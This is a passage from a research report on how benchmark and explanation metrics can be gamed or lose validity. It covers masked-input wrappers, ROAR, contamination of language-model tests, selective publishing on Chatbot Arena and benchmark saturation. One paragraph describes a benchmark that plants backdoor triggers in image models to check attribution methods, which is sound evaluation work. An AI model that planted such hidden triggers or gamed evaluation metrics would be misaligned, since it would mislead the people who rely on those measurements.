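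The last column shows a score that the search did not target. Lower is better, and the highlights found by the search did best. Another score that the search did not target measures how well the ranking matches the effect of deleting each word separately. On that score, the search's highlights reached 0.44 and LIME reached 0.53.

Stronger evidence comes from models with a known mechanism. Zhou and Shah gave sentences random labels and then inserted words that matched the label, such as "excellent" or "terrible", so that a model could only succeed by using the insertions. When they inserted single words, the highlights chosen by search and those from LIME both included all of them. When they inserted whole phrases for one label only, the search found 92% of the inserted words and LIME found 84%. When they inserted phrases for both labels, the search did slightly worse than LIME, finding 67%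 of the words compared with 72%.

This suggests that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be reasonable targets when nobody can alter the model, at least for short texts and the one kind of classifier studied. However, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites work on images by Poppi and colleagues in which an obviously wrong heat map, Fake-CAM, outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

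### Training the model on masked inputs

The wrapper works because a normally trained model was never trained on masked text, so its output on such text is largely arbitrary. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed including masked text in training. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on unmasked text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised it by up to 22.9 points on masked text.

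For each BoolQ text, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of highlights and kept the best. Comprehensiveness reached 0.56 for normally trained models and 0.32 for models trained on masked text, a far larger change than the change in accuracy. They explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some deletion that pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1. Nobody had tried to exploit the score here, so two honest teams could get quite different scores merely because their models react differently to text with words removed.

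The method of deleting words also affects the results. On film-review sentences, replacing deleted words with zeros reduced a normally trained model's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with a special mask symbol. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists adjusting such evaluation settings among the ways to manipulate explanation metrics. Hase and colleagues found in a separate comparison that training on masked text almost removed the differences between deletion methods.

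Hase and colleagues consider it safe to maximise both scores once a model has been trained with their repair, and they did so themselves. Their best search method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.48 on BoolQ models trained this way, compared with 0.36 for LIME. However, they judged the highlights by the same two scores that the search maximised, so the result does not show that these highlights explain the model better.

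The training would not stop a team from adding a wrapper afterwards, because a detector could still distinguish fragments from full texts. The training therefore protects a leaderboard only if the organisers control the model. Hsia and colleagues discuss this repair but did not test their wrapper on models trained this way.

### Retraining after removal

An older fix, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains a new model for every highlighting method. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for images. Researchers delete the method's highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method scores. Masked images are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them, and a wrapper around the original model has no effect on the new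 one.

Retraining takes a lot of compute and has a known weakness. If two parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain.

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a heat map marks the exact outline of a bird, the blank patch is shaped like a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a classifier on the shapes of the deleted areas alone, without any pixel values, and found that they contain a great deal of information about the class. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports similar leaks on small artificial datasets built from logical rules. A method that finds the right pixels can get a poor ROAR score because the retrained model can still identify the class from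 the shape of the blank patch. A variant called ROAD aims to reduce this leak.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the heat maps can improve both scores. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about how the model works. They compared blurred and original maps across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of deletion, for a total of 81 comparisons. The table shows how often blurring improved the score.

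| Type of blur | ROAR | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Each value replaced by the largest one nearby | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| Each value averaged with its neighbours | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small. They probably arose because deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes connected patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left the new model 71% accurate, while deleting one random rectangle of the same size left it only 28% accurate, although neither choice depended on the model.

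The paper also proves that an explanation can get a better ROAR score without using any information about the model. In a simplified version of the proof, the label always equals the first of two binary inputs. Half the models rely on the first input and half on the second, which is useless for predicting the label. A faithful explanation marks whichever input a model relies on. After deletion and retraining, accuracy is 50% for the first group and 100% for the second, because the first input is still there, so the average is 75%. An explanation that always marks the first input lowers the average to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

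This is the clearest case of someone raising a score that was introduced to fix an earlier one. It requires no detector or secret code, and a team could raise the score unintentionally by smoothing its heat maps to make them look better. The experiments cover only images, and text highlights may not have the same bias towards connected patches.

### F-Fidelity and planted causes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines two of these ideas. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with parts deleted at random. Because these deletions do not depend on any explanation, they cannot leak its shape. To score an explanation, it deletes a random portion of the highlighted area, but no more than was deleted during fine-tuning. It uses the same copy for all the explanation methods in a comparison.

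To test the metric on explanations whose correct order they knew, they replaced increasing shares of a good heat map with noise and checked whether each metric ranked the noisier versions lower. The table shows rank correlations with the correct order for Grad-CAM heat maps when the metric deletes the highlighted parts. The signs are reversed from the paper so that 1 is a perfect result.

| Metric | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny-ImageNet images |
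|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | -0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | -0.99 | -0.63 |
| Random partial deletion, no fine-tuning | -0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisiest maps as the best. F-Fidelity was much more accurate, but its ranking still contained errors. For short film reviews, simple deletion already put all versions in the right order, so the study gives little reason to expect F-Fidelity to outperform deletion on the kind of text that Hsia and colleagues used.

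Adding noise is also a mild test, because it damages explanations without optimising them for the metric. A team that wanted to win could fine-tune its own copy of the model using the published procedure and search for highlights that score well on that copy, much as Hsia and colleagues did with EVAL-X. No one appears to have published an attempt to do this, so it is unknown how well F-Fidelity resists deliberate optimisation.

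Another approach gives the evaluator information that the highlighting method lacks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model predict a chosen class. The researchers know which part of the image caused the prediction. The clean pixels that replace the highlighted ones carry no information about the chosen class, so the shape of the highlights should reveal very little about it. As with Zhou and Shah's inserted words, a method cannot simply compute the trigger from the scoring formula. However, the benchmark covers only causes that researchers can plant, and a method that finds a planted trigger may still miss what a model has learned from ordinary data.

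## Replications with fresh test items: how much overfitting comes from reusing a test set

The wrapper and the blurred heat maps can raise scores on new inputs too, but overfitting to a test set raises scores only on that set. Researchers can therefore measure it by scoring the same systems on new questions of the same kind, as they have done for image classifiers, prediction competitions and language models.

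### How scores give away hidden answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team can get a good score on a yes/no test without knowing any of the answers. The team submits many lists of random answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the lists it kept. These lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The table gives the expected accuracy on a test with 7,405 questions, the same number as in HotpotQA's test set.

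| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.5% | 52.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 58.2% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 50% |

The best single list hardly improves, because the team wrote all the lists before it saw any scores. For k submissions written in advance like these and n questions, the probability that any score misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(-2ε²n). With 7,405 questions and 95% probability, one score is within 1.6 points of its true value, and 100 scores are all within 2.4 points. The largest error therefore grows only as √(log k / n).

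This guarantee fails when submissions depend on earlier scores, as the majority vote does. The error can then grow at the rate √(k / n). For n = 7,405 and k = 100, the two expressions come to about 0.025 and 0.116. Both leave out constant factors, so they describe how fast the error grows, not how large it is. The majority vote in the table gains only 0.026 from 100 lists.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to limit what a team can learn from its scores. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01, a team at 0.75 that submits a system scoring 0.755 sees 0.75 again. If its next system scores 0.764, the team sees 0.76.

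Random lists rarely beat the previous best by the margin, and each success makes the next one less likely, so the attack yields few useful scores. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the displayed score differs from the true score of the team's best submission by at most the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its submissions.

For 100 submissions and 7,405 questions, this expression is 0.12, no better than the 0.116 for ordinary scores. The Ladder's advantage appears with many more submissions. At 10,000, its expression is still only 0.13, while √(k / n) exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can do better than √(log k / n).

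In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, ordinary scoring soon became badly biased, but a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin did not. When the Ladder was applied to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-rating competition, it changed only a few places in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a sound ranking but doesn't show whether it would repair a bad one.

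A team can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which works even if teams hold several accounts.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

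In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the original test sets for almost a decade. The team drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

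Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows an early and a leading model for each dataset.

| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

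Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, so the gains from years of tuning were not limited to the old images. Rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, the leading model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

These slopes make the later models look slightly better than they are. When a model is already right 98% of the time, harder images lower its accuracy by fewer points than they would lower a weaker model's. To correct for this, Recht and colleagues also fit their data after converting each accuracy into the matching point on a normal curve. On that scale, both CIFAR-10 models in the table lose about 0.45 units, AlexNet loses 0.32 and PNASNet loses 0.36. The leading models therefore lost about as much as the early ones, which still gives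 no sign of substantial overfitting.

The most likely reason for the fall is that the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten crowdworkers whether each candidate ImageNet image showed its class, then built three test sets that differed in how often workers had said yes:

| Images chosen | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
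| To match the original set | 0.73 | -11.8 |
| At random from those with a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | -3.2 |
| Those with the highest share | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have correct labels, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them, which shows how sensitive it is to the selection of images. The workers' choices do not explain the whole fall, however, because the original images have an average share of 0.71, close to that of the set with the largest fall.

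The design also can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this would require a second test set split at random from the original collection.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions split the test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all test items, but until the deadline they see only their score on the public part. The score on the private part decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

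The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores were nearly equal. The exception did not split its public and private data at random. Even in the most popular competition, with about 35,000 submissions, improvements on the public part carried over to the private part.

Overfitting was somewhat more visible among the top tenth of submissions, where it matters most. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of these submissions were about one point too high. Statistically significant gaps between public and private scores were also more common than chance should produce, especially among the leading submissions, but with tens of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is significant.

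The larger gaps mostly came from faulty splits or small tests. One competition had only 90 items in the public part of its test, and another had about 4,000 items from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items. HotpotQA falls somewhat short of that with 7,405 questions, but many fewer teams have competed on it.

Both replications contradict the worst case in the theory. One possible reason, according to Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who only check whether a new system clearly beats their previous best behave much as if they were using the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that image classifiers resemble one another, so the number of really different submissions may be smaller than the total. Reuse is not always harmless, though. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied programs that tune a model's settings against one set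 of data, and found overtuning in about 40% of runs.

### Language models that have already seen the test

Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which can include published test questions with their answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen even if a team never submits a model for scoring. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that contamination is a much larger risk for language models than for the image classifiers in the earlier replications.

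*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) replicated GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, with 1,205 new problems called GSM1k, which people wrote without help from language models. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones were probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that partial memorisation contributed. But even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

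Experiments that add test items to the training data confirm that contamination can raise scores:

- **A ranking reversed.** For *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 science questions. It scored 100% on them, ahead of GPT-4o mini's 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions it scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The second difference is small for 100 questions and could be chance, but the loss of the small model's 15-point lead is much clearer.
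- **One copy of a test.** *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models with up to 344 million parameters. A single copy of a mathematics test in the training data lowered their error on it below the level that unlimited computing power was predicted to reach without the copy. Further training on other text diluted the effect, and much larger models may behave differently.

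Evidence from current models is mixed. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings. Across 40 tasks of varying difficulty, agents had no consistent advantage on findings published before their models' knowledge cutoff. However, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess missing parts of existing test questions much more often than those of newly generated ones.

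The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, and 80% of GSM8K.

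The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Average with reproduced items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment probably overstates its dependence on memory, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The remaining 17.2% comes from the 19.9% of problems that it did not reproduce, of which it solved about 86%. It may have memorised some of these too without reproducing them in full. The study shows that the test leaked, but measuring how much the leak raised ERNIE's score would require fresh problems.

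*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a rerun of MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Current models can lose more than ten percentage points when familiar tasks change, although some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

New items do not remove every form of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes tests with new questions based on source material that was in the training data, and tests whose questions follow a familiar template. Bean and colleagues add that even without a leak, researchers keep the methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark, which over time has an effect similar to reusing a validation set.

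### Choosing which results to publish

A company can also overstate its results by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users, who each compare two anonymous answers to their own question. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many versions there, including Meta, which tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

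To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. It correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their ratings. But a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from chance.

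*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the size of this gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

The ratings of the identical copies, whose intervals extend about 21 points either way, allow a rough check. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 22 points too high. More votes per copy would reduce this error, so LMArena's estimate seems closer to the effect of chance alone. Versions that really differ can produce larger gains, but part of those gains would be real.

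LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast new votes after a model's release. The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions, but marks the resulting score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes.

Collecting new votes corrects for lucky scores, but not for a model built to please voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). New voters with the same tastes would probably also prefer such a model, whether or not its answers were more useful.

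### What fresh questions could show about explanations

A fresh test set for an explanation benchmark also cannot detect metric overfitting, because it uses the same score as the old one. For example, Hsia and colleagues' wrapper would keep its high comprehensiveness score on new reviews.

The replications described here test class labels, answers, program code and user preferences, and none covers an explanation benchmark. The results for image classifiers and Kaggle suggest that repeated submissions have probably not inflated HotpotQA scores by much, but this is an inference from other tasks. Testing current language models on new questions would add a further problem, because they may have been trained on the Wikipedia articles behind those questions.

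A replication of HotpotQA would also have to account for differences between annotators. If new workers marked supporting facts by slightly different standards, fact-F1 could fall for every system even without overfitting, much as accuracy did on the new ImageNet images. Researchers would learn more from checking whether later systems lose more points than earlier ones than from the overall drop.

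## A survey of 60 benchmarks: how common saturation is

Even without overfitting, a leaderboard becomes less useful when its best systems have nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is among 60 text benchmarks for language models. They count a benchmark as saturated only if its top scores are also close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top scores are similar but well below that level, they consider the benchmark stagnated.

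### How the saturation index works

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. Akhtar and colleagues chose five because most of the leaderboards they studied have results for only five to seven recent, strong models.

Let s₁ and s₅ be the scores of the first and fifth models, as fractions between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of test questions. The calculation first replaces n with a smaller "effective" size, m = √n, and uses it to estimate the standard error of the gap:

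SE = √( s₁(1 - s₁)/m + s₅(1 - s₅)/m )

It then divides the gap by this error and converts the result R into an index S:

R = (s₁ - s₅) / SE

S = exp(-R²)

S is 1 if the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

On Math-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the top-ranked model scores 99.2% and the fifth-ranked scores 98.2%. The effective size is 22.4, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. R is 0.30 and S is 0.92, so saturation is very high.

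The surveyed benchmarks have from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions. Akhtar and colleagues use √n because the full n would make the largest tests' standard errors so small that these tests would almost never count as saturated.

### HotpotQA's five leading systems

The survey does not include HotpotQA, so this report applies the survey's formula to HotpotQA's distractor leaderboard. The HotpotQA site lists the top five joint-F1 scores as 77.54, 76.95, 76.69, 76.54 and 76.02. First and fifth place are 1.52 points apart on a test of 7,405 questions.

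| | Effective size √n = 86 | Full size n = 7,405 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 6.4 points | 0.69 points |
| R | 0.24 | 2.19 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| Saturation | Very high | Very low |

The same five scores fall into the highest or the lowest category, depending on the choice of m. The full n is correct if the only source of error is which questions happened to be in the test. Using √n treats HotpotQA as a test with 86 questions. One could defend √n as a rough allowance for errors that more questions would not remove, such as those from annotators' habits, but Akhtar and colleagues did not estimate their size.

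The error formula is also only approximate for joint-F1. It is exact when every question scores 0 or 1, but joint-F1 gives partial credit, so its scores vary less from question to question and the formula overestimates the error. The leading system matches the reference exactly on 50.53% of the questions and the fifth system on 49.81%, which puts the full-sample standard error between about 0.38 and 0.69 points. The formula also overestimates the error because it treats the two systems' errors as independent, although both systems answer the same questions and probably fail on many of the same ones.

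The gap also looks more meaningful than it is because it compares the highest and lowest of five scores. Even if all five systems were equally good, chance would usually produce a larger gap between those two scores than between the scores of two systems chosen in advance. With independent errors and the standard error of 0.69 points, five equal systems would show a gap of at least 1.52 points about 18% of the time. If their results correlated at 0.5 across questions, this would happen only about 2% of the time. HotpotQA's first system is therefore probably better on joint-F1 than its fifth, but confirming this would require both systems' scores on each question.

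### How much the choice of sample size matters

HotpotQA is not unusual. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The other 49 all moved towards less saturation, because a larger effective size always lowers S. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

The paper works through five benchmarks in detail. The table adds HotpotQA and recalculates S for all of them with the full n.

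| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

The categories were designed for √n, so they can mislead when the index is calculated with the full n. Math-500 then has an S of 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Yet its R is 1.40, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the difference between its first and fifth models could still be chance. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

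### What the survey found

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks mainly from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Most of the benchmarks they kept appeared in at least five reports. They added others to cover features such as multilingual questions. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties.

Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%), including 14 where it was very high. These counts would probably be much smaller if they were calculated with the full n instead of √n.

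Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend was not statistically significant, and in groups of about 20 benchmarks, a difference of 12 percentage points is only two or three benchmarks.

Age was a more consistent predictor in a regression that also included test size, popularity, format and other features. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but that figure seems to describe only how well it matched the 60 benchmarks used to fit it. With so many predictors and so few benchmarks, a close fit is weak evidence that the model would predict saturation in other benchmarks.

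The survey also compares different benchmarks at one time instead of following each one as it ages. Developers may have stopped reporting some old benchmarks because they were saturated, so the survey could omit them and understate the effect of age. Older benchmarks may also have been easier from the start, which would make the survey overstate that effect.

The other consistent predictor was test size. Larger tests showed less saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. If two benchmarks have the same top scores, the one with more questions has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S. More questions do make it easier to tell models apart, but the regression is not independent evidence of this.

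Several features that people expect to delay saturation made little difference:

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to test data | 56 public, 4 private | Similar saturation |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed choices, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Question wording | 14 based on templates, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual ones less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |

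Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test sets do not protect a benchmark from saturation, but their survey includes only four private benchmarks, which is too few to support this. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. Private test sets are also mainly meant to prevent contamination, and an uncontaminated benchmark can still become saturated as models improve.

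Popularity did not clearly matter either. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but after the researchers accounted for age, the correlation was 0.22 and not significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, though its situation has since changed.

### An earlier survey of score histories

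Concern about saturation predates current language models. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, from 2008 to mid-2021. They followed the record score on each benchmark over time and used a program to group the resulting curves by shape. Only curves with at least five records over at least a year were included, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks:

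| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little progress | 378 | 35% |
| Little progress, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The 35% here and the 48% in the newer survey measure different things, so the difference is not evidence that saturation has become more common. Ott and colleagues counted curves that flattened, some of them from the same benchmark, while Akhtar and colleagues counted benchmarks whose top models had similar scores at a single point in time. Ott and colleagues also estimated, from a check of 20 datasets, that their source, the website Papers With Code, contained only about a third of the papers with record results. These gaps can make progress look slower or more sudden than it was.

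The older survey is more useful for explaining why progress stops. Systems may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, or researchers may not know how to improve them further or may have lost interest. HotpotQA's distractor leaderboard has had no new entries since August 2023, which suggests that lost interest explains at least the most recent part of the plateau.

### Mastery and lost resolution

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news. If a benchmark measures an ability well and the best models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. In other cases the models still differ in ways that matter, but the test can no longer detect the differences because it is too small, too easy or faulty.

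The index cannot separate these cases because it has no independent estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score instead, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition, and S depends mainly on the gap and its error. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation rather than mastery, but LiveBench still counts towards the 29 benchmarks.

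HotpotQA's ceiling is also uncertain. The leading system's joint F1 of 77.54 is about five points below the original crowd workers' 82.55. But Yang and colleagues counted each worker's best match among several annotations, while the leaderboard uses a single reference. Under the leaderboard's rules, people would probably score below 82.55, so the best systems may be closer to human agreement than they appear. Yang and colleagues also report an upper bound of 96.37, which a single worker is unlikely to reach because it uses the best match between any two workers on each question.

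A plateau can end quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC-AGI. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) list it as an example of stagnation that a technical breakthrough resolved. The benchmark now looks saturated. ARC Prize runs the tests, and its score table, *Results*, lists five models from October and November 2026 that all scored 98.5%. For these five, S is exactly 1 at any sample size.

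ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar turn-based environments, where they must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported in March that people could solve all the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and three other models had scored between 97% and 99.1%.

There is some evidence of mastery here besides the score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. That model scored 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Under the standard setup it scored 62.7%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The saturation index accounts only for the limited number of questions, so it would miss the 37-point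 difference caused by the setup.

SWE-bench Verified is a clearer case of lost resolution. It contains 500 programming problems from real software projects and uses automatic tests to check each solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

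They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if the programmer had chosen another name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the record. A model could score higher, since some have passed faulty tests with the help of information from their training data. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but estimates that a smaller share of the problems, 5 to 10%, are faulty, which would leave more room for real improvement. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

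### Saturation and the validity of explanation scores

None of the 60 benchmarks in the survey ranks systems by the quality of their explanations. The data include model scores and benchmark properties such as age, size and format, but no human judgements of explanations. The survey therefore cannot show whether explanation scores lose validity over time.

The index can be high whether or not the score is valid. If the top five systems on an explanation leaderboard all score 80, S is 1 whether they all give excellent explanations or have all learned to copy the annotators' habits.

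The index can even fall when a score becomes less valid. Suppose five honest teams have almost equal comprehensiveness scores, and one adds the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built to recognise masked text. Its score would rise far above the others even though its explanations stayed the same, and the leaderboard would look less saturated.

Saturation makes validity harder to test. If each additional point of joint-F1 raised readers' ratings by 0.1, readers would rate HotpotQA's first-ranked system only 0.15 points higher than its fifth. The standard error of a system's average utility rating in the human study is about 0.17, so a study of that size would often put the two systems in the wrong order even if joint-F1 were perfectly valid.

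## Yearly human evaluation in translation and summarisation: what happens to metrics as systems improve

Human studies of explanation scores are mostly small, and few researchers have repeated them. Machine translation has a much longer record of human evaluation. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives teams new texts to translate, and people rate the results. In a parallel competition, other teams submit metrics, which are programs designed to predict those ratings. The organisers then check how closely each metric's ranking of the translation systems matches the human one. These comparisons cover many years in which the systems kept improving.

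For their *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 metrics on the output of about 20 systems in each of 16 language pairs. Twenty systems give 190 pairs of systems to compare, compared with 36 for the nine ranked systems in the HotpotQA study.

### Strong systems, outliers and small samples

In 2019 Ma and colleagues, who organised the metrics competition, recalculated the metrics' correlations with human ratings using only the best systems in each language pair. The correlations fell as they removed weaker systems, and some dropped below zero. The metrics seemed to be failing at comparing the best systems, which was what developers most needed them for.

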